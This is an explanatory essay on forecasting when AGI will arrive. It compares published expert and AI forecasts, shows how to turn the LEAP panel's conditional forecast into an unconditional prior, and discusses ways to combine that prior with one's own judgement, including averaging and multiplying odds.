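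AI forecasting systems have improved very quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of real-world questions. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison involves some extrapolation. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

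Metaculus also runs a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. The newsletter *Telling the Future* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares the contest wins to exhibition matches but agrees that the systems are now close to skilled humans.

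Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price before they answer. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores and found that no entrant, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. If so, equal scores on these questions may mean only that the best humans and the best machines are equally good at staying close to the market price. Forecasters have no comparably well-tested market price for AGI in 2045.

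None of these contests tests forecasts over decades, because researchers don't want to wait that long for results. Alexander mentions only one study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers only humans. The evidence for the human advantage also comes mainly from short-range forecasts. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, which is little evidence of how well they can forecast the 2040s.

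There is direct evidence against trusting AI forecasters on the subject of AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. He suspects that their usual method of slightly adjusting a historical base rate works badly for AI. FRI's researchers told him that asking a system to assume short timelines doesn't help, because it raises all its AI forecasts without working out what the assumption implies. A reader who asks one for the date of AGI will probably get a quick summary of published opinion with some caution added.

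### Does near-term accuracy identify the right timeline?

There is only weak evidence that a good record of predicting AI so far makes someone's date for AGI more reliable. In the 2022 tournament, FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

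People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who don't differ much on how fast benchmark scores will rise. Lifland thinks the scores are a good guide to AGI and Erdil doesn't, so a reader can't learn from next year's scores which of them is right. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey, four years after publishing a median forecast of 2050 that she has since abandoned.

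A bad record is more informative than a good one. Suppose someone expects AGI late in the century because they think AI will be poor at mathematical reasoning for decades. The events of 2026 have refuted that reason, so their date deserves no weight unless they have offered another reason for it. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad result, so they seem to have misjudged how fast AI was improving, and their 1% deserves little weight today.

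Accuracy has also varied with the kind of question. Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and revenue but were right that it would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The errors on capabilities matter more to a foundation worried about AGI, which is defined by what machines can do. A ministry interested in transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, should also give weight to the accurate forecasts about the economy.

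### Correcting for past underestimates

If forecasters have usually predicted dates that were too late, it is reasonable, up to a point, to use earlier dates than theirs. Someone who confidently expects next year's survey to give an earlier date thinks this year's date is too late, and should use an earlier one now. Such an expectation isn't absurd, since the ESPAI date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier in eight years.

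It is hard to know how much to adjust. In 2025 LEAP experts thought AI would need about five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, and it took about one. Dividing the time to AGI by five would move the panel's median from 2050 to 2031. Basing the adjustment on the GDP forecasts, which needed no correction, would leave the median at 2050. Neither result is an obvious guide, because automating every office job is not much like solving mathematics problems with checkable answers, and is also different from raising GDP.

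Alexander describes two ways to interpret the run of errors. The first is that forecasters made a single mistake about the speed of AI progress from 2022 to 2026, which affected many questions because AI abilities rise together. On this view, generally accurate forecasters will sometimes be unlucky like this, and there is no reason to expect the same error again. The second is that AI is an unusual field in which reasoning from general principles, such as the steady gains from more computing power, works better than careful adjustment from the past, so the errors will continue. Four years of closely related results aren't enough to show which interpretation is right.

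Forecasters have also begun to correct themselves. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much. Todd believes he had fixed his main errors within months. Anyone who adjusts a forecast for errors it already accounts for will correct it twice. Corrections can also go too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks some people overreacted to the METR report, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

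On balance, a small correction towards earlier dates seems justified for LEAP and ESPAI, and a small one towards later dates for company leaders. A reader should correct LEAP and ESPAI mainly by adding some probability to the next few years rather than dividing every date by the same number, because the surprises have been about how soon things happen. She should also keep this correction separate from anything she has learned since the forecast came out. For example, the apparent Millennium solution came four months after LEAP's AGI survey closed, so it is new evidence about AI, and she would be counting it twice if she also treated it as proof that the panel is biased.

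### Choosing a forecast

A forecast should be chosen first by the milestone it predicts. A student deciding whether her research skills will still be valuable in five years needs a forecast of when AI will be able to do research, and a date for the automation of every occupation would mislead her. The forecast should also be recent. An 18-month-old forecast might have been good enough a few years ago, but ESPAI's respondents hadn't seen most of the AI systems that people now use at work.

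A forecast should give probabilities for several dates and state any conditions, such as the absence of a deliberate slowdown. Forecasts from company leaders mostly don't meet this standard, and the leaders' financial interest makes it hard to know how far to trust the rest of what they say. A forecast's authors should also have made predictions that others could check. Where possible, a reader should take the median of a varied group, though a larger group is not always better. In the Metaculus comparison, a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the professionals than a team of the ten best.

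No source is strong in every respect. The AI Futures Project publishes its reasoning in more detail than anyone else and has the most recent forecast, but a handful of people with similar views produced that forecast, and a single report changed it substantially. Metaculus is nearly as current, but its volunteer forecasters are harder to assess. LEAP has a precise definition, published percentiles and a panel drawn from several professions, and most of the panelists have little to gain from any particular date.

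The forecaster in the running example has no model of AI and cannot judge METR's report herself. In December 2026 she chooses the LEAP experts' AGI forecast, which is seven months old and comes from a panel that has more often predicted progress too slow than too fast. Someone equally careful who cared most about having the latest evidence could have chosen the AI Futures Project's forecast, and would now be planning for AGI to arrive about twenty years sooner.

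## Turning a published forecast into a usable prior

The forecaster in the running example has chosen the LEAP experts' AGI forecast, which has a headline median of 2050. She can't use 2050 as her own median, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts were not sure it would. She also needs probabilities for years they did not mention. To convert the forecast, she has to work out which milestone it describes, what conditions it depends on, how much probability the headline leaves out, what curve to draw through the stated points, and how old it is.

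### The milestone behind the name

For this survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the institute's summary instead describes the milestone as AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher standard for each task but doesn't require success in every occupation. The forecaster should use the fuller definition, which the institute presents as part of the question.

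Other forecasts use terms that sound similar but cover different things.

| Term | What has to happen | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did | Not specified | Not specified |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Left out | Up to five times that of human labour |
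| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better than human workers | Included | Lower than that of human labour |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better than human workers | Included | Lower than that of human labour |

Everything in the table except transformative AI could arrive without anyone putting it to use.

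A forecast for one milestone can sometimes set a limit for another. AGI as LEAP defines it has to outperform leading professionals at everything, including research, so AI that good at research will arrive no later than AGI. The student with the doctorate can therefore treat the chance of AGI by a given year as a minimum for the chance that AI will outdo most researchers by then.

Transformative AI has no such fixed relation to AGI, because companies might take years to put AGI to use, or weaker AI might change the world first. For a ministry that cares about effects, another question in the same LEAP survey is more suitable. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by how much they changed society. Level 9 includes agriculture and the industrial revolution, and Level 10 is reserved for changes as large as the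 rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. The ministry can start from the total of 35% without needing a date for AGI.

### How much wording can matter

The best evidence about wording comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The gap is puzzling because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

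Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption when forecasting HLMI, but not when forecasting full automation. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Considering these hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupations". Some may also have forecast when employers would actually replace people, despite an instruction to ignore that.

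The form of the answer had a large effect too. The organisers asked half of the respondents for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half for its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. LEAP's quartiles are years given for fixed probabilities, the form that produced the earlier dates. If the institute had asked for the chance of AGI by 2039 instead, the experts might well have given a lower probability than their quartiles imply.

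Most people who hear about the researcher survey hear only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven reported either date, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. Definitions also change as they pass from one author to another. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is far less than the survey required. Anyone adopting a forecast should read the original question before relying on a summary of it.

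Dates from different surveys aren't comparable, even when read carefully. HLMI includes physical work and must cost less than human labour, so it should arrive later than LEAP's AGI. Yet the researchers surveyed in December 2024 put HLMI at 2042, eight years before the LEAP experts' headline date for AGI. The forecaster therefore can't convert one date into the other by adding or subtracting a few years for the difference in definition.

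### Forecasting what other panelists will think

For the LEAP question, experts gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this agreement. They did not give the probability that AGI itself will exist by some date.

An earlier LEAP question of this kind caused a dispute in November 2025. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each as the best description of reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

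Suppose an expert sees a 40% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. If she reports the weighted average of the two cases, her answer is 39%, close to her real probability. If she reports the share in the more likely case, her answer is 5%. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell which she did. Within weeks, the institute reworded its report to give the 23% as an expected share of panelists.

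Critics also complained that the slow scenario already assumed a lot, including AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. There was no option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the scenario that fitted best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That is a fair defence of the question, but it means the 28% for slow progress combines very different futures. Neither figure can be converted into a probability of AGI by 2030.

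The newer AGI question avoids the main error because it asked for the probability that a majority would agree. The forecaster can use the answer as a probability, but she has to decide how closely agreement will follow AGI's arrival. Experts may take years to accept that a system meets the demanding definition, in which case AGI would exist before the forecast date. They might also agree too early. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's Astra model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek report on a Bloomberg article. The institute plans to run the panel only through 2028, so a vote in 2050 is hypothetical. The forecaster has no good estimate of the delay, so she treats agreement and arrival as the same event and remembers that this could be wrong by a few years.

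### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Some forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's for 2027, hold only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. To remove the condition, a reader needs two more numbers, the chance of a slowdown and the chance of arrival despite one:

chance of arrival = chance of no slowdown × chance of arrival without one + chance of slowdown × chance of arrival despite it

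Suppose a reader accepts a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown. She puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%, and the chance of arrival despite one at 20%. (Again, the numbers are invented.) Her overall chance of arrival by that date is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. A common mistake is to leave out the second term, which gives 42% and assumes that a slowdown would always prevent arrival by then. The condition usually matters less for later dates, since a two-year delay has little effect on the chance of arrival by 2050.

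Estimating the probability of a slowdown takes judgement about politics and companies, so someone who builds a technical model may be no better at it than the reader. The probability can also change quickly. In September, Insider.gr reports, OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff he was open to slowing down, and Dario Amodei publicly called for slower development.

The LEAP question contains no such condition. The experts could consider regulation, war and public backlash when they answered, so the forecaster should not reduce their probabilities again for the slowdown they could already foresee. The HLMI forecast is conditional like the AI Futures Project's, but on a wider range of events, because the survey's respondents had to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

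Sometimes it is better to keep the conditional forecast. A campaign group deciding whether to push for a slowdown needs to know what would happen without one. If it used a forecast that already included a good chance of a slowdown, it would underestimate how much its work could change.

### From a headline of 2050 to a median of 2057

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' quartiles for the date, assuming this happens, were 2039, 2050 and 2065. The quartiles therefore divide that 80% into four parts of 20 percentage points each.

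| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Calculation | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 0.8 × 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% halfway between those dates, so the unconditional median is about 2057. Someone who copied the headline would have a median seven years too early and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 instead of 40%. The headline can also mislead when compared with other forecasts. Another forecaster's unconditional median of 2055 would look later than LEAP's 2050, but it would be slightly earlier than LEAP's unconditional median of about 2057.

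The remaining 20% covers AGI after 2100, AGI that never arrives, and AGI that most panelists refuse to recognise. If the forecaster thinks half of it reflects doubts about recognition, she can raise the chance of AGI by 2100 to 90%, which moves her median to about 2053. But she has no evidence for that split, so she leaves the 20% unchanged. Dropping it and rescaling the rest to 100% would restore the headline she has just corrected.

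Multiplying the published numbers gives only an approximation. The 80% and the quartiles are medians of separate sets of answers, so any one expert may not have given all of them. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying the medians gives 40%. Multiplying each expert's own two answers gives overall chances of 19%, 40% and 36% for AGI by 2050, with a median of 36%.

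In this example, the expert who most doubts AGI this century also expects it soonest if it comes at all. Real experts are probably more consistent. If those who are most confident about AGI before 2100 also tend to expect it earliest, the same people will be near the middle of both lists, and multiplying the medians gives nearly the right answer. The institute could get the exact figure by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median. Without those answers, the forecaster should treat the 40% as approximate.

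### Drawing a curve through a few points

The forecaster now has four points, but the earliest is 13 years away. She needs a probability for the next five or ten years, which the experts' stated quartiles don't give. The simplest solution is to start from a probability of zero in 2026 and join the points with straight lines. She could also fit a standard smooth curve, such as a gamma distribution, which rises to a single peak and then tails off, or a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale.

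| Curve | AGI by 2031 | AGI by 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 8% | 15% | about 2057 |
| Gamma | 5% | 14% | about 2057 |
| Lognormal | 2% | 11% | about 2057 |

(For the two smooth curves, the calculation counts time from 2026, fits the quartiles that assume arrival before 2100, and multiplies by 0.8.)

All three curves have the same median and come within about three percentage points of the experts' quartiles. Yet the chance of AGI during a five-year doctorate is almost four times as high with straight lines as with the lognormal. The lognormal rises very slowly at first, which would make sense for a project that had only just begun but is hard to justify for AI in 2026. The smooth curves also put some probability after 2100, although the question allows none. The forecaster uses straight lines, which give the highest chance for the next few years and so already make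 part of the small correction towards earlier dates that the panel's record supports.

Analysts who publish survey results face the same problem for each of hundreds of respondents. For the researcher survey, the original analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points before averaging the curves. Adamczewski shows that this distorted some answers badly. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

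He replaced these curves with flexible ones that match every stated point, and the combined forecast barely changed. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, so the bad ones had little effect on the average. This is reassuring about the published survey results but not about the forecaster's own curve, because she has only one curve and no stated point before 2039.

The method of combining the curves had a much larger effect. The original analysts took the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median and also merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations.

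| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for full automation differs slightly from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

The same survey can therefore support a 50% chance by 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski is moderately confident that merging the two questions is an improvement, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He chose the median partly for convenience, because taking the median of the years gives the same result as taking the median of the probabilities.

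The mean and the median differ most when a minority holds extreme views. Suppose five experts put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5%, but the 60% estimate raises the mean to almost 18%. For early dates, the median of a panel like this understates the average probability. For late dates, people who think the milestone may never come lower the mean, which is why the mean forecast for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

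LEAP's AGI figures are medians, while the 35% for an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution by 2040 is a mean. The straight-line curve gives about 22% for AGI by 2040. Some of the difference between 35% and 22% may come from experts who expect AI to transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI, but some probably comes from comparing a mean with a median. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how far transformative AI will precede AGI.

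The median expert's quartiles also leave out much of the disagreement between experts. They show how unsure a typical expert is, but someone who doesn't know which expert to trust should be less sure than that. If, for example, disagreement accounts for half of the total variance in answers to the AGI question, the full spread is about 1.4 times (the square root of two) as wide as a typical expert's. The lower quartile would then move from 2039 to about 2035, and the upper one from 2065 to the early 2070s. Because the one-half share is only an assumption, the forecaster keeps her 20% for 2039, but she should regard it as more likely to be too low than too high.

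### Dating the prior

The experts answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Seven months have passed by December, and the forecaster assumes that most panelists don't think AGI arrived in that time. If the straight line started in May, those months would account for a little under 1% of the probability. Removing that share and rescaling the rest would lower the chance by 2039 from 20% to about 19%, a change well within the procedure's error. This adjustment matters much more for an old forecast, as it did for the biological anchors curve.

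| AGI, as LEAP defines it, by | Forecaster's prior |
|---|---|
| 2031 | 8% |
| 2036 | 15% |
| 2039 | 20% |
| 2050 | 40% |
| 2057 | 50% |
| 2065 | 60% |
| 2100 | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% |

The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens by then. By the same multiplication, their overall chance of AGI reaches 40% in 2047, three years earlier than the experts' does.

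She should write the definition and the closing date of 11 May next to the table. The experts could take into account anything public before then, but not later news, such as METR's finding in November that AI development at Anthropic was running roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

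## Combining the prior with one's own judgement

The forecaster's prior gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a median of 2057. She still has no model of AI, but she has formed an impression from spending the autumn working alongside AI agents. If she had never heard of the panel, she would put the chance at 60% and her median at 2035. Her all-things-considered view should account for both sets of numbers, but common ways of combining the two probabilities give results from 27% to 77%.

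The right method depends on what kind of impression she has. If it is a noisy guess, she should move it a long way towards the panel's forecast. If it is a second opinion on much the same facts, she can average it with theirs. If it rests on evidence that the panel lacked, she should combine that evidence with theirs by multiplying odds.

### Pulling a hunch towards the published date

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) illustrate a common mistake with an editor who finds a novel more impressive than 95% of similar books and predicts that its sales will be in the top 5%. He has matched his forecast to his impression, as though nothing else affected sales. If his impressions had no connection with sales, his best forecast for every book would be the average. They probably have some connection, so his forecast should lie between the average and his original figure, and the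 worse he is at picking bestsellers, the closer it should be to the average.

Their corrective procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Estimate the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, based on its particular features.
4. Estimate how well such intuitions predict outcomes, as a correlation between 0 (no connection) and 1 (perfect prediction).
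5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + correlation × (intuitive estimate − average)

Suppose the editor expects sales of 12,000, and similar books sell 4,000 on average. To estimate the correlation, he considers how often he could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more. If he could do so 80% of the time, he doubles 0.8 and subtracts 1 to get 0.6, which Kahneman and Tversky accept as a crude substitute for the correlation. His corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

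The forecaster can use the panel's median in place of the class average. If her hunches have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcomes (an invented figure), her corrected date is:

2057 + 0.4 × (2035 − 2057) = 2048

This stretches the procedure beyond its original purpose. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no reference class, and the date of AGI is a similar question. The panel's median is itself a forecast, so if the panel is biased, the correction will move her estimate towards that bias. Because the panel's forecast already contains a good deal of knowledge, her correlation should measure only what she adds, such as how often the truth is on her side of the panel's estimate. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion, and nobody had systematically evaluated it even for its original purpose.

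The formula also corrects only a point estimate, while she needs a probability for 2039. If she moved the panel's whole curve nine years earlier, she would get about 36% by 2039, but also a nearly 14% chance that AGI had arrived by the end of 2026, which it hasn't. Removing that share and rescaling the rest leaves 26% by 2039 and a median of about 2054, which undoes most of her correction.

Kahneman and Tversky have a separate rule for the width of a forecast. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the interval for a single case should be √(1 − correlation²) times as wide as the interval for the class. With a correlation of 0.4, that is 92%, so a hunch good enough to move the date by nine years narrows the range by only 8%. The panel's distribution isn't bell-shaped, but the result should still caution anyone who feels sure that AGI will arrive between 2032 and 2038. In the studies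 Kahneman and Tversky cite, the truth typically fell outside people's 98% intervals more than a quarter of the time.

One drawback of the procedure is that it almost never predicts anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a fallible judge who tries to pick out exceptional cases will also wrongly pick many ordinary ones. Cautious forecasters underestimated AI's progress in 2025 and 2026, so the objection has some force here. But the forecaster has no record of spotting exceptions, and keeping the panel's wide range already allows for an early date.

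### Averaging the two probabilities

The corrective formula is a weighted average in disguise. With a correlation of 0.4, her date gets 40% of the weight and the panel's gets 60%. She can also average the probabilities themselves. The linear average of 20% and 60% is 40%. The alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, for which she multiplies the two odds and takes the square root:

√(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, or 38%

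Averaging makes sense when two people have seen much the same evidence but may have misjudged it in different ways. Some of their errors cancel out, and neither has new evidence to justify an estimate more extreme than both. Averaging is also a reasonable fallback for someone who can't say what her impression is based on. But equal weights imply that she is as good a judge of AI as a panel of experts. If she gives her own view 10% weight, the linear average is 24% and the geometric average is 23%.

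The two kinds of average differ much more when one of the numbers is extreme. If the panel gave 1% and she gave 50%, the linear average would be about 26% and the geometric one 9%. Very low probabilities have more influence on the geometric mean. This is an advantage if the people who gave them thought carefully about the difference between 1% and 0.1%, but otherwise a drawback, since a single careless zero makes the whole result zero.

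Because she will revise her forecast many times, her averaging method should also give the same answer whether she averages before or after an update. Suppose some news has a likelihood ratio of 2. With the linear average, she gets 54% if she updates both numbers first and 57% if she averages first. The geometric mean of the odds gives 55% in either order.

Averaging people's views one at a time causes a similar problem. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone at 30% who meets a person at 50% and then a person at 80%. If she takes the linear average each time, she ends at 60%, but meeting them in the opposite order would leave her at 52.5%. To avoid this, she would have to remember every opinion she had taken into account and average them all at once.

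A case devised by the philosopher David Christensen illustrates a problem with averaging. A doctor is 97% sure of the right dose for a patient. She asks an equally qualified colleague, who works it out independently and is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging would slightly lower the first doctor's confidence, even though her colleague has confirmed her answer.

### Multiplying the odds

Easwaran and colleagues propose that the doctor multiply the two odds instead. Her odds are about 32 to 1 and her colleague's are 24 to 1, so the result is about 768 to 1, or 99.9%. They call the rule "upco", short for updating on the credences (degrees of belief) of others.

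A coin example shows why multiplying odds can be right. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Two people toss it separately. One sees two more heads than tails, which makes the odds that the coin favours heads 4 to 1, or 80%. The other sees one more tail than heads, which makes the odds 1 to 2, or 33%. All their tosses together contain one more head than tails, which makes the odds 2 to 1, or 67%. Multiplying 4 by 1/2 gives the same odds, while averaging the two percentages gives 57%.

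The two people can therefore combine their evidence perfectly without telling each other what they saw. Franz Dietrich showed that upco effectively adds another person's evidence to your own when the opinions concern objective chances, such as the bias of a coin. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) build on this result in *Updating on the evidence of others* and show that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to settle disagreements between experts. Upco also gives the same result regardless of the order in which people consult each other. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg show that no other standard rule has this advantage if people also carry the change through to their related opinions.

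AGI by 2039 is not a coin toss, so the forecaster needs a different reason to multiply the odds. Easwaran and colleagues provide one by assuming that people are more likely to report high probabilities for things that turn out to be true. In the simplest version, a report of 80% is twice as likely as a report of 40% if the event will happen, and a third as likely if it won't. A report of 60% then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. They present upco as a shortcut for people who can't work out how likely someone was to report a given number, but still regard full Bayesian updating as the correct standard.

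The forecaster has adopted the panel's 20% as her prior, so she can treat her own impression of 60% as if it were someone else's report. Multiplying the odds gives 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, or a probability of 27%. Her impression adds only seven percentage points because the simple form of the rule treats 50% as no evidence and 60% as weak evidence in favour.

### What the impression started from

The value of 50% has no special claim to be the starting point. Suppose the two people with the coin had known that it came from a bag in which only one coin in ten favours heads. Each would then have started from odds of 1 to 9, and those odds would be part of both final answers. Multiplying the answers would count them twice, so the two people would have to divide by them once. For AGI, the same correction gives:

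combined odds = adopted odds × (impression odds / baseline odds)

The baseline is the probability she would have given before she saw the evidence behind her impression. The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio of that evidence. Easwaran and colleagues use an equivalent formula for people who share background knowledge. In their example, friends in Southern California know that four days in five are sunny, so a friend who gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday has told the others nothing new.

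| Her baseline | Likelihood ratio of her evidence | Combined with the panel's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5 | 88% |
| 10% | 13.5 | 77% |
| 20% | 6 | 60% |
| 36% | 2.7 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 60% | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 9% |

(Her impression is 60% in every row.)

Two colleagues might both put the probability of AGI by 2039 at 60% after seeing different evidence. One started at 10%, because she had always thought of AGI as science fiction, and raised her estimate when she was startled by what AI agents could do. The other started at 80%, because he grew up expecting robots everywhere, and lowered his estimate when the agents kept making silly mistakes. The first has therefore seen strong evidence for AGI by 2039, while the second has seen evidence against it. If each takes the panel's forecast as a prior and updates it on their own evidence, the first ends at 77% and the second at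 9%.

For this reason, a forecaster cannot use a bare impression as a likelihood ratio. She has to say what she believed before and what changed her mind. If nothing did, and 60% is what she has always assumed, she has no evidence to add and should stay at the panel's 20%. In that case upco gives the same result as full deference. The table also shows that the linear average of 40% is right only for someone whose baseline was about 36%.

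She can check her baseline by estimating the likelihood ratio directly. Moving from a baseline of 10% to 60% implies that what she saw at work this autumn was 13.5 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2039 as it was if AGI is coming later or never. That is hard to believe, since capable office agents would be common in 2026 even if AGI were due in 2050. She might decide that she can defend a ratio of at most 2, which would raise the panel's 20% to 33%. In that case, her move to 60% was an overreaction. She should also exclude anything the panel already knew, as the next section discusses.

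Another way to reduce the effect of her evidence is to raise its likelihood ratio to a power below 1. With a power of one half, 13.5 becomes 3.7 and the combined figure falls from 77% to 48%. Easwaran and colleagues use powers in this way to give some people more weight than others, but they point out that the results can be odd. If you start at 50% and give someone a weight of 2 because you respect their judgement, you treat their 80% as if it were 94%, which implies that you know better than they do what their evidence is worth.

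### The objection from the die

Upco seems to fail badly with a fair die. Suppose two people each give a 1/6 chance that the next roll will be a six, which is odds of 1 to 5. Multiplying the odds gives 1 to 25, or about 4%. But both people were already right, so learning that they agree should not change their estimates. Either kind of average leaves the answer at 1/6.

The reply is that the baseline is wrong. Both people got their 1/6 from the shape of the die, and neither has any evidence about this particular roll. A baseline probability of 1/6 is odds of 1/5, so the calculation is 1/5 × 1/5 ÷ 1/5, which leaves the odds at 1 to 5. They could also apply the rule to all six faces instead of to "six" and "not six". Each face then gets 1/6 × 1/6, which rescales to 1/6.

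This answers the objection, but it also reveals a weakness. The simple form of upco assumes that all the listed possibilities were equally likely at the start, so the result depends on how someone divides them up. Suppose the forecaster uses three periods instead of two:

| AGI arrives | Panel | Her impression | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 43% |
| 2040 to 2065 | 40% | 30% | 0.12 | 43% |
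| Later or never | 40% | 10% | 0.04 | 14% |

Her chance of AGI by 2039 has risen from 27% to 43% only because she divided the later years in two. This is the same problem with the principle of indifference as in the cube factory example. Easwaran and colleagues don't claim to solve it. They recommend choosing a baseline that fits the case, so she has to state one.

They do offer some guidance on how finely to divide the possibilities. In their example, a hiker wants the philosopher Hilary Putnam's help identifying a tree they can both see. Putnam had written that he couldn't tell a beech from an elm, so the hiker uses his opinion only on whether the tree is deciduous or a conifer, and keeps her own view of how likely each species is within each group.

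The forecaster's hunch is similarly coarse. She suspects that AGI is coming soon but has no idea whether 2031 is more likely than 2036. She should use the hunch to change the total probability for the years up to 2039, and keep the panel's proportions within the periods before and after that date. If her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, the total by 2039 rises from 20% to 33%. Every probability within the earlier period rises by the same factor of 5/3, so the chance of AGI by 2031 goes from 8% to 13%. The probabilities for later years fall to compensate, and the median moves from 2057 to 2050. Unlike the corrective formula, this method gives her a whole curve.

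### How people actually use advice

Psychologists have tested how people combine their own estimates with other people's. According to *Seeking advice*, the most consistent finding is that people give others' estimates too little weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) call this egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*.

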